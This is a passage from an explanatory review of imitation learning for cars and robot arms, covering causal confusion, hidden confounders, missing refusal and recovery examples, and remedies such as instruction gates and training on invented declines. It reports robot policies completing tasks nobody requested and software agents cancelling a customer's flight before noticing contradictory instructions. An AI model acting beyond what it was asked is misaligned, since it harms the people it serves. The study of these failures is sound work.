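Another way to find the right cues is to record where the driver looks. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked people's eyes while they played 15 Atari games for 1,160 minutes in total and drove in the CARLA simulator for 71 minutes. Their method turns the gaze points around each moment into a map of where the person was looking in the image. Training penalizes the network when its strongest internal responses fall in different parts of the image from the driver's gaze. The finished policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

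Across the games, the method improved on ordinary cloning by an average of 13%, and by 27% when the screen also showed the previous action. In the driving tests, the improvement was 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. The paper's summary gives a higher figure of 76% for driving, but this compares the method's improvement with that of the next-best method. The researchers chose ten driving tasks where they thought causal confusion was most likely, so the gain on ordinary roads could be smaller.

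Gaze data helps when the misleading cue and the real one are in different parts of the image. It provides little information about timing, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues state that their method isn't designed for the copycat problem. But a gaze record could help distinguish an operator's decision to decline from inattention.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, applied de Haan's mask search to a modern robot policy. Their method, Causal-ACT, controls a simulated robot that passes a red cube from one arm to the other. Six other cubes sat in fixed positions during all the scripted demonstrations. When the researchers removed those cubes, the ordinary policy's success rate fell from 89% to 23%, while the policy with the mask search succeeded 82% of the time.

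The robot never moved the extra cubes, so this failure can occur without the feedback that Spencer and colleagues describe. It still fits their broader diagnosis, because the demonstrations never showed the table without the extra cubes. Training on scenes with varying numbers of extra cubes worked even better, succeeding 91% of the time, but it required new demonstrations, while the mask search needed only trial runs. When the policy doesn't affect the cue, though, trial runs reveal whether the policy relies on it only if someone changes the cue, since a policy that relies on the extra cubes does well as long as they stay in place.

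In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026), Guo, Dong and colleagues called this whole family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They include robots that ignore their instructions in the family. They note that each case has needed its own fix or expensive help from an expert, and that nobody has shown that a fix specific to one case works on another. Causal-ACT is a partial exception, since it applies de Haan's search to a different kind of cue.

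Guo and colleagues study a large robot policy that stays fixed while a small network learns to correct it from an operator's actions. If the large policy would move the arm 5 cm and the operator moves it 2 cm, the correction is −3 cm. If the small network is given the large policy's intended action, it can subtract the 5 cm exactly, so it must predict the operator's 2 cm from the images alone. They prove that this task is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, however much data there is.

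In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large policy succeeded in 57.5% of attempts on its own. Corrections from a network that received the intended action reduced this to 40%, while corrections from one that received only the size of the intended movement raised it to 95%. A clone with enough data could perform well despite the extra input, so the proof doesn't show that the input must do harm. Guo and colleagues attribute the harm to a small network and a handful of corrections, much as Spencer and colleagues blamed a limited model and a shortage of data in 2021.

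### The tail light that the camera missed

Spencer and colleagues agree that more data won't help when the learner can't observe a cue the demonstrator used. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022; first appeared in 2020) gives an example from highway driving. Drones film the traffic from above, and a policy learns to control a car's acceleration from the positions and speeds of that car and the one in front. The human driver also reacts to the front car's tail light, which the drone can't see.

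The drone films every passing car, whatever its driver does, so the rule for choosing which cars to record isn't the cause of the problem. The recordings include all the right situations but omit some of what the driver knew.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the example to three binary variables. Z stands for what the drone records, L for the tail light and X for the driver's action. The four combinations of Z and L are equally likely, and exactly one action succeeds in each.

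| Z (recorded) | L (not recorded) | Successful action X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The driver knows both Z and L and always chooses correctly. In the recordings, she takes each action half the time, whether Z is 0 or 1. A clone that reproduces these frequencies from Z alone chooses at random, so it is right half the time. Every other policy that uses only Z, even one that always picks the same action, has the same success rate, because each action is right half the time for either value of Z.

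The held-out recordings wouldn't reveal the difference either, because the clone takes each action exactly as often as the driver did. Only the outcomes show that the driver took those actions at the right times.

### When imitation can still work

Cloning is valid if the learner can use everything that influenced the expert's action. Zhang and colleagues also prove a more general condition, the π-backdoor criterion. It requires a set of recorded features, available to the policy, that accounts for all of the association between the expert's action and the outcome except the action's own effect. If such a set exists, cloning from those features gives the same distribution of outcomes as the expert. If none exists, knowing which variables influence which is not enough to guarantee success.

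On the highway, the tail light fails this test because it affects both what the driver does and which action is safe. If the driver reacted to the light out of habit and it made no difference to the outcome, a clone could ignore it and do equally well, even though it wouldn't brake at the same times as the driver.

An extra input can also break a policy that would otherwise work. In another version of the highway example, the tail light affects the driver but not the outcome, so the front car's speed is all the clone needs. The extra recorded input is whether a car in the left lane is braking. That car reacts to both the tail light and the weather, which affects the outcome but isn't in the recordings.

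The left car's braking is therefore a collider. It correlates with the driver's action in the recordings because both depend on the tail light, so a clone that receives it as an input will copy it. The clone then reacts indirectly to the weather, although the driver did not. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between each clone's outcomes and the driver's, where zero means identical distributions. The gap was 0.002 for a clone that used only the front car's speed and 0.29 for one that also used the left car's braking.

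Spencer's argument about unlimited data doesn't apply here, because a larger dataset would only make the second clone copy the misleading link more precisely. A developer couldn't tell from the recordings alone that the left car's braking was a harmful input, since it does help predict the driver's action. To decide to leave it out, the developer would need to know what affects what.

Even when no suitable set of features exists, the recordings may contain an intermediate result through which the action has all its effect on the outcome. The learner can then match how often the expert gets that result instead of copying her actions. Suppose the outcome depends only on whether the car ends up at a safe distance from the one in front. One action leads to a safe distance 20% of the time and the other 70%, and the expert achieves it 50% of the time. A policy that chooses the second action with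 probability (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.6 matches her rate. This only works if the developer can calculate each action's effect from the recordings, which a hidden common cause can prevent.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, extend this work to cover both hidden factors that the expert sees but the learner doesn't and noise that neither can see. They use the earlier history of each recording as an instrument, a variable related to the learner's inputs but not to the noise. Judges' leniency served a similar purpose in the bail research. Their method did better than earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks. It still can't recover the tail light in Zhang's example, because the history would have to contain some trace of it.

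### Saving only the clips with braking

Causal confusion can arise even in fully recorded data, as it did when a policy trained on the invented log of 10,000 moments never started to brake. But a recording rule can make the problem much harder to solve.

Suppose the car saves only clips that contain braking. The recorder starts when the brake light comes on and runs for 60 moments, so each clip misses the first moment of braking. The 100 clips then contain:

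| | Light off | Light on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the road (driver brakes) | 0 | 1,900 |
| Road clear (driver does not brake) | 4,000 | 100 |

The rules "brake whenever there is a pedestrian in the road" and "brake for a pedestrian only if the light is already on" give the same answer in all 6,000 recorded moments, but a car that follows the second never starts to brake. A network with good enough vision could learn the right rule from the full log, but with these clips, neither perfect vision nor a million more clips would help. Reweighting fails too, because calculating the weight for a pedestrian with the light off would mean dividing 2,000 by zero.

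A recorder that keeps a short buffer can avoid this. Suppose each clip starts 10 moments before the light comes on and ends 10 moments after it goes off. The clips then include the 100 moments when the driver started to brake, but only 1,900 moments of clear road with the light off. With the original 3% error rate, the network's detections of a pedestrian while the light is off are right 97 times and wrong 57 times. A policy trained on these clips would start to brake, unlike the one trained on the full log. Discarding most of the uneventful driving therefore has a similar effect to reweighting, though the policy would sometimes brake unnecessarily on clear roads.

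The buffer still leaves out situations in which the driver chose not to brake. Like the cup films, these clips would mislead a model about people's intent, because they show the pedestrians who stepped out but not those who waited at the kerb. To learn the difference, the model would need some clips saved at random, whether or not the driver braked.

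## Robot arms that were never shown when to hold still

The driving logs included many moments when the driver did nothing, but datasets for robot arms seldom include such moments. An operator receives an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and the recording ends once the bowl is on the plate. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, point out that a vision-language-action (VLA) policy trained on these recordings gets no examples where the right response is to hold still. Such cases will arise when the robot is in use, for example when its speech recogniser drops a command or picks up a nearby conversation, or when someone asks for an object that isn't there.

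The learner has the same gap here as in the cup films, but the cause is slightly different. The teleoperator in the cup example turned down 900 people, whereas people who record robot datasets usually work through a list of tasks chosen in advance. They may never have refused anything, in which case there are no missing refusals to recover and someone would have to create examples.

### Why engineers delete the pauses

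Raw recordings do contain some stillness, because operators wait before they start and hesitate before they grasp. *MoMaGen* (2025) attributes many of these pauses to operators in simulation having trouble judging depth and slowing down before they touch anything. Engineers often delete these still steps. *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced an open-source VLA policy, removed every step in which the arm barely moved and the gripper didn't change. Without this cleaning, policies like OpenVLA learned to copy the pauses and could freeze indefinitely. *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) does the same, and *SCAP* (2026) removes still steps from the beginning, middle and end of each recording, however short they are.

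A short pause in a demonstration can leave a policy stuck, because many policies choose each action from the current observation alone. In the demonstrations behind *VREgo* (2026), a person put a cube down, kept the hand still for about a second and then opened it. The policy had no information about how long the hand had been still. Each new observation during the pause matched the last one, so the policy kept predicting no movement and often never released the cube.

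Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested the effect of such pauses on a real arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. The recordings began with a wait, typically 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved. A Diffusion Policy model trained on the full recordings failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts. When Cowling cut the wait from the training recordings, the failures to start fell to 15 of 150. A model trained on uncut recordings and tested alongside the new ones failed in 9 of 10 attempts, so a change in the equipment probably doesn't explain the improvement. But two other models trained on uncut recordings started in most attempts, so the wait doesn't always cause freezing.

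The problem also affected some kinds of policy far more than others. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action policy, failed to start in 94 of 200 attempts after training on the uncut recordings. ACT and π0.5, trained on the same recordings, started in all 610 of their attempts.

The operator had already accepted the job before these waits, so they are not examples of declining one. Diffusion Policy received no instruction as input, so it could learn from them only that an arm in the starting position should stay there. Keeping the waits in the training data teaches some policies to hesitate over jobs they should do, but deleting them still leaves no example of a job the robot shouldn't do. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports that filtering out small movements prevents pauses but can make a policy worse at its task, perhaps because delicate steps need small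 movements.

### Six policies in one kitchen

Jang and colleagues tested six trained policies in simulation on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. All ten take place in the same kitchen with the same objects. They include opening a drawer, turning on the stove and putting a bowl on a plate. Five of the policies were public, and the sixth was a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further.

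They took 20 starting arrangements from each task, 200 in all, and ran the policies from the same arrangements with different instructions:

- nothing at all;
- a neutral request, "do something";
- nonsense, "xxx";
- a request involving an absent object, such as "open the refrigerator door";
- an impossible request, such as "paint the cabinet red";
- the instruction for a different one of the ten tasks.

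The fixtures and the policy's random noise also stayed the same, so only the instruction could explain a difference between two runs. The usual Libero score measures whether the robot completed the assigned task. Jang and colleagues checked all ten tasks after every step. They also recorded whether the arm held still, which meant that it stayed within 5 cm of its initial position, touched nothing and completed none of the tasks.

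With an empty instruction, all six policies moved in all 200 episodes. Five of them often completed a task nobody had requested.

| Policy | Assigned task completed, normal instruction | Any task completed, empty instruction | "do something" | "xxx" | Most common task with an empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% | Bowl on plate |
| GR00T (fine-tuned) | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% | Wine bottle on rack |
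| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% | Bowl on plate |
| GR00T (official) | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% | Bowl on cabinet |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% | Bowl on plate |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | Turn on stove |

SmolVLA usually moved rather than waited, despite its low figures. With an empty instruction, it touched the stove before anything else in 198 of 200 episodes. With "do something", it touched nothing in 153 episodes, but its arm typically travelled 42 cm.

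The usual score, the share of episodes in which the robot completes the assigned task, would have hidden most of this activity. Each task supplies a tenth of the starting arrangements, so a policy that always puts the bowl on the plate will match the assigned task about a tenth of the time. π0.5's score of 9% with an empty instruction could therefore be mistaken for inactivity.

The researchers ran two of the other tests only on the GR00T policies. When the instruction named a different task, the fine-tuned version completed that task in 92% of episodes and the official one in 96%, so the instruction determined which task they did. Yet neither held still in any of the 400 episodes with impossible instructions, and they completed one of the kitchen's tasks in 61% and 73% of them, respectively. Only the fine-tuned version was given requests involving absent objects, and it completed one of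 the kitchen's tasks in 63.5% of those episodes.

Xie and Alanwar had already found part of this pattern (*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, 2026). According to Jang and colleagues, they found that another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, completed the newly named task in 97% of episodes when the instruction changed, but fell back on one default task when the instruction was gibberish or empty. Xie and Alanwar didn't measure whether the policies started at all.

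### When the scene gives the task away

On many other benchmarks, a policy can do well without reading the instruction. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, blame the way people collect the data, which is to repeat one task many times in one scene. Write v for the image, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. Bayes' rule gives

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

If every picture of a cabinet comes with "open the cabinet", the image already determines the instruction. Both probabilities in the fraction are then 1, and the best policy is simply p(a | v), which doesn't involve the instruction. In terms of information, what the instruction can add about the action is limited by how uncertain the instruction is once the image is known:

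I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The limit is zero bits when each scene has one task. With ten equally common tasks in the same scene, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

Lian and colleagues trained one set of models on images alone and compared them with models that also received the instructions.

| Test | Images only | Images and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa (24 tasks) | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
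| LIBERO-Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

Only LIBERO-Goal has several tasks per scene, and there the score without instructions is close to 10%, which is what a policy would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random and completing it.

The small gaps on the other tests show that a policy doesn't need the instruction, but they don't show that a policy trained with instructions ignores them. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that it does. The researchers told a policy to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, then replaced the instruction with "xxx", and the arm made nearly the same movements. When they removed the bottle, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. These are illustrative examples rather than counts. Jang and colleagues cite a larger test on LIBERO-Object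 by Jiang and colleagues. When the instruction named a different object, four policies still went for the original one in 86.5–98.3% of trials. This reliance on the scene is a form of causal confusion.

LIBERO-Goal forces a policy to use the instruction when it chooses a task. It doesn't force the policy to use the instruction when it decides whether to start, because a similar limit applies to that choice:

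I(ℓ; start | v) ≤ H(start | v)

Every demonstration includes a start, so the right-hand side is zero. The instructions in LIBERO-Goal can therefore carry up to 3.3 bits of information about which task to do, but none about whether to do one. This matches how the two GR00T policies behaved.

As a remedy, Lian and colleagues propose rewarding a policy for actions that reveal which instruction it received. This raised success on a different benchmark, SimplerEnv, from 55.2% to 66.5%. The reward can strengthen a link between instruction and action that is already in the data, but nothing in these data links the instruction to holding still.

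### Three ways to stop the arm

Jang and colleagues first put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of each instruction. It never stopped any of the six policies from starting. Three of them completed more unrequested tasks than before, and SmolVLA almost stopped following normal instructions. The policies had learned to treat text as a description of a task, and they seem to have read this sentence as one too. However, the researchers tried only one wording.

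Their second remedy is a gate that compares two predictions. Before the arm moves, the policy predicts its first few movements twice from the same image and the same random noise, once with the real instruction and once with an empty one. If the two predictions are nearly the same, the instruction has made no difference, and the gate holds the arm still for the whole episode. The researchers measured how much each policy's predictions vary from random noise alone and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of that variation. For the fine-tuned GR00T, the threshold was 1.18. The typical difference was 0.23 for "do something" and 2.67 for a normal instruction.

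| Policy | Success on normal instructions | With the sentence | With the gate | Held still by the gate when there was no task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T (official) | 96.0% | 94.5% | 97.0% | 99–100% |
| GR00T (fine-tuned) | 92.5% | 88.0% | 91.5% | 98.5–100% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 82.0% | 95.5% | 96–100% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 1.0% | 67.5% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 73.5% | 66–100% |

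The gate worked on every policy except π0.5, where it let through 34% of the "xxx" episodes and blocked 22% of normal ones. The blocked instructions came mostly from three tasks, including the one π0.5 most often does without an instruction. This suggests a weakness in the gate's design. If a policy puts the bowl on the plate by default, asking it to do so changes little, and the gate can treat a valid request as no request.

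The gate also checks whether the instruction changes the robot's first movements, not whether the robot can carry it out. Jang and colleagues tried it on empty, neutral and nonsense inputs. An instruction the robot can't carry out, such as "Paint the cabinet red", could still pass if it sends the arm towards the cabinet. The gate can't keep checking as the task goes on, because a later check would stop legitimate work. By step 75, the fine-tuned GR00T's predictions for different valid instructions were usually within the threshold of each other.

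A simpler safeguard would block all movement unless the instruction contains text. For the fine-tuned GR00T, this would have prevented the 126 unrequested completions in the 200 episodes with an empty instruction, but not the 121 with "do something" or the 126 with "xxx".

### Training on invented declines

The third remedy adds the missing examples of holding still. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T on 200 demonstrations, and in 15% of the training samples they replaced the instruction with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters. They kept the images in those samples but changed the target action to holding still. They ran the fine-tuning three times with different random seeds. The control is the fine-tuned GR00T in the tables above, which had the same starting model, demonstrations and settings but no replaced instructions.

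With empty, neutral and nonsense inputs, the three new policies completed no tasks in 1,800 episodes, whereas the control completed a task in 60.5–63% of its episodes. On normal instructions, they performed within about 3 percentage points of the control. They were less reliable at keeping the arm in place. Depending on the input, the first policy held still in 87.5–100% of episodes, the second in 1–57% and the third in 25–81%. In nearly all the other episodes, the arm drifted without touching anything. An average drift of 0.17 mm per step adds up to about 5 cm over 300 steps.

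Arms running the second and third policies typically drifted between 4 and 8 cm, so these policies' rates depend heavily on the 5 cm threshold, which Jang and colleagues chose after seeing the results. A higher threshold would have made these two policies look much steadier, but it would hardly have changed the findings for the original six, which nearly always moved the arm far enough to touch something.

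The extra training didn't help with instructions involving absent objects. All three policies started every time and completed some task in 66–70% of episodes, compared with 63.5% for the control. This is the positivity problem again, because the training data never paired an instruction that looked like a task with holding still. The policies learned to decline text that doesn't look like a task from the examples added to the data, but they had no examples from which to learn that "open the refrigerator door" needs a refrigerator.

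Research on models that answer questions about images has found a similar limit. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a model trained on 12,000 examples, half of which involved rejecting a false question about a valid image. The model did not learn to decline a valid question about an invalid image.

Examples of declining may work better when they closely match the accepted cases. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) trained an image-editing model on pairs of feasible and infeasible requests. The model then refused 93% of infeasible requests and only 0.8% of feasible ones. Before this training, reminding the model that it was allowed to refuse had raised its refusals to just 5.2%. The result may not carry over to robot arms, because a picture edit is much easier to call off than a movement already under way. However, an earlier robotics paper, *RationalVLA*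 (2025), fine-tuned a VLA policy to output no action for defective instructions.

### Failing a task and refusing it

A robot that doesn't complete an impossible task may have declined it or tried and failed. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) separates the two by comparing each run with one in which the same policy receives a valid instruction in the same scene. Its 2,826 test cases include contradictory instructions, absent objects, false descriptions of where things are and physically impossible requests.

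All eight policies that Hou and colleagues tested completed the original task less often when the instruction conflicted with it or with the scene. π0.5 still completed it 77.2% of the time, down from 94.5%, while OpenVLA fell from 78.7% to 22.5%. When a policy succeeded with the valid instruction but failed with the conflicting one, the arm's movements were only 13–37% smaller on average, whereas stopping would have reduced them by 100%. Most of the policies' failures were therefore not refusals in any ordinary sense.

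Hou and colleagues also stress that the first 20 actions followed similar paths in both runs, with average similarity scores of 65–85%. This is weaker evidence, because both runs start from the same point and the score falls slowly with distance. If the arm in the valid run moves steadily for 6 cm, an arm that never moves is on average 3 cm away from it and still scores at least exp(−0.03/0.10), or 74%.

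Telling the policies to check for problems first didn't reliably help. For π0-FAST, the extra text cut completions by 20.8 percentage points when the instruction was invalid and by 38.8 points when it was valid.

Planners respond much better to such prompts. A planner is a vision-language model that turns an instruction and an image into written steps, which another system carries out. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six planners 6,069 instructions that they should not have carried out. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39%, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model built for robots, abstained on 16.5%. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, adding an explicit abstention policy and a few examples to the prompt raised the robotics model's rate from 18.2% to 93.6%. However, every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a planner that refused everything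 would score 100%. Planners probably respond to these prompts because their training text contains many refusals, whereas a motor policy's demonstrations contain none.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this weakness in a test of software agents, which book travel or manage files through other programs. Each of its 263 pairs contains a task the agent should do and a nearly identical one it shouldn't. The agent scores only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of those they shouldn't. Some cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

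Success on one half of a pair was almost uncorrelated with success on the other, with an average correlation of −0.10. Software agents don't learn from recordings of robot arms, so missing hold-still demonstrations can't always be the reason a model acts too readily. A broader cause in both groups of models may be that developers mostly train and test them on tasks they are supposed to complete.

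### Adding a "not found" action

Sometimes a robot can't tell that it should decline an instruction until it has looked around. In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) study robots that navigate through scans of real buildings to find an object. They wrote a second version of each of 2,362 ordinary training instructions, naming a plausible object that wasn't in the room. They also gave the robot a "not found" action and a reference route for searching the room.

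This comes closer than the other studies to putting declines back into the training data, since half of the training instructions now ended in one. But a robot trained by imitation to use the added action could still report "not found" too early. Many routes through a room are reasonable, and the recordings don't mark when a search is complete, so the robot can learn to copy the final report without learning how much searching justifies it.

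Su and colleagues compared their own system, ROAM, with DUET, an existing navigation policy with the extra action, in buildings new to the robots. ROAM uses a trained policy to reach the room and language and vision models to search it.

| | DUET | ROAM |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the right room | 53.8% | 58.6% |
| Reached it and gave the right answer | 33.8% | 37.6% |
| Share of the room's objects seen | 69.5% | 82.1% |

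ROAM searches more thoroughly than DUET, but the first two rows imply that its answers are hardly more accurate. Once in the right room, DUET was right 63% of the time and ROAM 64%. Half of the test instructions named an absent object, so a robot that always answered "not found" would be right about 50% of the time. Seeing more of the room helps only if the robot recognises what it sees, and Su and colleagues attribute 31% of ROAM's false "not found" reports to recognition problems.

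### What retraining would show

The best causal evidence comes from comparing the fine-tuned GR00T with the three versions trained with hold-still examples. They differed only in those examples and in random variation between training runs, so the examples almost certainly caused unrequested completions to fall from around 60% to zero. The comparison is weaker evidence that a lack of such examples explains why all six policies act without being asked, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

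The design of the policies may also matter. In Cowling's experiment, two types of policy froze in many attempts, while two others trained on the same recordings never froze. The deleted pauses are an even less certain cause, since Jang and colleagues did not compare policies trained with and without them. They also ran all their tests in one simulated kitchen, where there was always something for the robot to do.

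None of these studies trained a robot arm from scratch on data that included real refusals. An experiment could do this by giving operators both valid and invalid instructions and recording what they did and what they refused. One policy would train on all the recordings and another on only the accepted jobs, with the same number of accepted jobs in each dataset. Both datasets would need to treat pauses before and during a job the same way, or the effects of refusals could be confused with those of hesitation. The most informative test would use instructions that name absent objects not found in any recorded refusal. A policy that held still for those instructions but still did the valid jobs would have learned something about the scene as well as the wording.

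## Robot demonstrations kept only when they succeeded

Even for the jobs an operator accepts, a robot dataset usually omits the attempts that went wrong. An operator who drops a cube can stop recording, reset the table and start again. If she saves the file, whoever prepares the data may delete it. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot training data, reports that developers often discard failed and clumsy attempts or label them only coarsely. Some automatic quality scores also assume that every demonstration completed the task. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption for its method, which ranks demonstrations partly by how predictable the operator's actions are.

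Keeping only successful demonstrations creates survivorship bias, as in the driving logs, but the missing cases are much easier to collect here because dropping a cube harms nobody.

How failures are removed affects whether the dataset shows how to recover from a mistake. If a curator deletes only the recordings that end in failure, the dataset keeps those in which the operator missed, tried again and succeeded. If the operator instead restarts the demonstration after every slip, the dataset contains no such recoveries.

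### What a policy does after a missed grasp

Suppose an operator records 100 clean demonstrations of putting a bowl on a plate. In every one, the gripper closes on the bowl, lifts it and carries it to the plate. The rules "lift after closing the gripper" and "lift after closing the gripper if the bowl is in it" both fit all 100 recordings. They differ only when the gripper closes on nothing, which never happens in the data. Even a policy that checked for the bowl would have no example of what to do when the gripper is empty.

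If the policy misses one grasp in ten and always continues without retrying, it fails at least 10% of its tasks. If it retried once, with the same chance of success, missed grasps would cause only 1% of tasks to fail.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, observed this failure in simulation when a policy missed a black bowl and then moved its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. They ran several policies on LIBERO's 130 tasks, found where runs went wrong, and saved 2,178 of the resulting scenes as new starting points. Six policies trained on LIBERO's ordinary demonstrations then tried to finish the original tasks from those scenes.

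| What the robot has to do | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the action | The gripper missed, but the object hasn't moved | 33% |
| Adapt the action | A juice carton has fallen on its side | 22% |
| Restore the object first | A failed grasp has pushed a bowl out of position | 14% |
| Clear something else away | A bowl blocks the way to a wine bottle | 3% |

The averages weight each policy and each of the four task sets equally. They are rough, partly because two of the policies have identical figures in 7 of 16 categories, which suggests a copying error. The scenes also probably come mostly from runs that ended in failure. If so, slips that a policy corrected on its own rarely became test cases, and the recovery rate across all slips is higher than these averages show. Still, the gap is very large. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1% of tasks from a normal start and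 23.0% from these scenes.

Besides missing data, infrequent observation also contributes to poor recovery. Recovery rates generally fell as the number of actions the policies executed between observations rose from 4 to 32. At 20 actions per second, a policy that executes 32 at a time moves for 1.6 seconds before it can detect that its gripper is empty.

### Adding failed attempts with a label

The simplest remedy is to keep the failures and label them. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated tasks with hidden traps, such as a card too thin to grip from above or a box with a transparent lid. The recordings came from general-purpose AI models that controlled the robot arm through written commands, not from human operators. The full collection contains 1,043 successful runs and 2,260 failures.

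The researchers trained two robot policies, π0.5 and DM0.5-MEM, either on successes alone or on both successes and failures. In the combined data, each instruction ended with "Outcome: success" or "Outcome: failure", and at test time the researchers always asked for success. They kept the amount of training the same and tested each policy on 31 new versions of the tasks.

| Policy | First attempt: successes only | First attempt: failures added | Within three attempts: successes only | Within three attempts: failures added |
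|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 30,000 training steps | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| π0.5, 50,000 training steps | 2 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| DM0.5-MEM | 5 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

With a fixed amount of training, every failed run takes the place of a successful one. If the training mix resembled the full collection, about two-thirds of it was failures. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't isolate the cause of the decline. A fairer test of whether failures do harm would train on the successes the same number of times and add the failures as extra training.

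There is also reason to expect little benefit from this method. A clone trained with outcome labels learns P(a | o, outcome), and researchers then use P(a | o, success) to choose its actions. With unlimited data, a clone trained only on successes would learn that same distribution. The failures can help only indirectly, for instance by improving the network's vision. They do add scenes in which the gripper has closed on nothing, but the actions recorded there didn't solve the problem.

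In *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (May 2026), Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata had more success using failed demonstrations by changing the network and selecting which failures to include. They recorded 50 successful and 50 failed attempts by human operators to lift a simulated cube. Their method learns a small set of numbers for each recording, and these numbers change what the network attends to. Training makes the attention patterns for successes more different from those for failures. At test time, the policy uses the numbers from the successful recording whose opening image looks most like the current scene.

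They then ranked the failures by how much their attention patterns differed from those of the successes, and retrained with ten failures at a time. Each figure below averages five training runs, with 100 attempts per run.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| 50 successes | 71.0% | 74.2% |
| Plus all 50 failures | 71.6% | 77.8% |
| Plus the 10 failures most like successes | 74.2% | 79.4% |
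| Plus 10 from the middle of the ranking | 76.0% | 78.6% |
| Plus the 10 least like successes | 70.4% | 71.8% |

A near miss may help because most of its actions are good. The arm approaches the cube correctly and goes wrong only at the end. But the evidence for keeping only the closest failures is weak. Ten moderately similar failures did almost as well as the closest ones with the new method and better with ordinary training, and results varied by several points between training runs. The evidence is clearer that the least similar failures didn't help. About 3 of the 8 points gained over ordinary training came from the change to the network, without any failures in the data.

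Failures are easier to use when a learner can treat them as something to avoid. In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 124,354 simulated runs by π0.5, of which 85,969 failed. They used a labelled subset to train a model that scores a robot's progress and recognises types of failure. A policy then practised five tasks by trial and error, with that model supplying the reward. Average success rose from 38.0% to 50.6% when the reward included penalties for failures, but only to 40.0% when a similar model rewarded progress and success alone. This is reinforcement learning rather than cloning, so it requires practice runs as well as recordings.

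### Adding recoveries

A cloned policy can learn to recover from a missed grasp by copying a demonstration in which the gripper opens, moves back and closes on the bowl. A failed attempt also shows the empty gripper, but it typically then shows the arm continuing with the task anyway, so it contains no corrective action to copy.

Zhao and colleagues tested the value of such recordings on a real robot arm that had to stack two blocks or put one in a basket. They first trained the π0.5 policy on ordinary successful demonstrations and let it run until it missed a grasp, dropped a block or placed one badly. Operators then recorded corrections that started from those failed states and finished the task. One copy of the policy was trained further with the corrections, and another with the same amount of extra ordinary demonstrations. Both copies also kept training on the original data and had the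 same training budget.

Over 50 trials per task, the policy trained on corrections succeeded 7.0 percentage points more often. The researchers also report this as a relative gain of 8.9%, which implies 86 successes in 100 trials, compared with 79. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The study's design is more convincing than the size of the gain, because it rules out the possibility that the corrections helped only by adding data.

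Recording corrections by remote control is slow because someone has to set up each failure and reset the robot afterwards. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people arrange failed scenes and film their own hands fixing them. They recorded about 517 recoveries an hour this way, compared with 49 by remote control. They tested the recordings on four real tabletop tasks, including stacking cubes and putting a brush in a cup. Each policy made 80 attempts from normal starts and 80 from failed scenes.

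| Training data | Success from a normal start | Success from a failed scene |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robot successes | 37.5% | 0% |
| Plus 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
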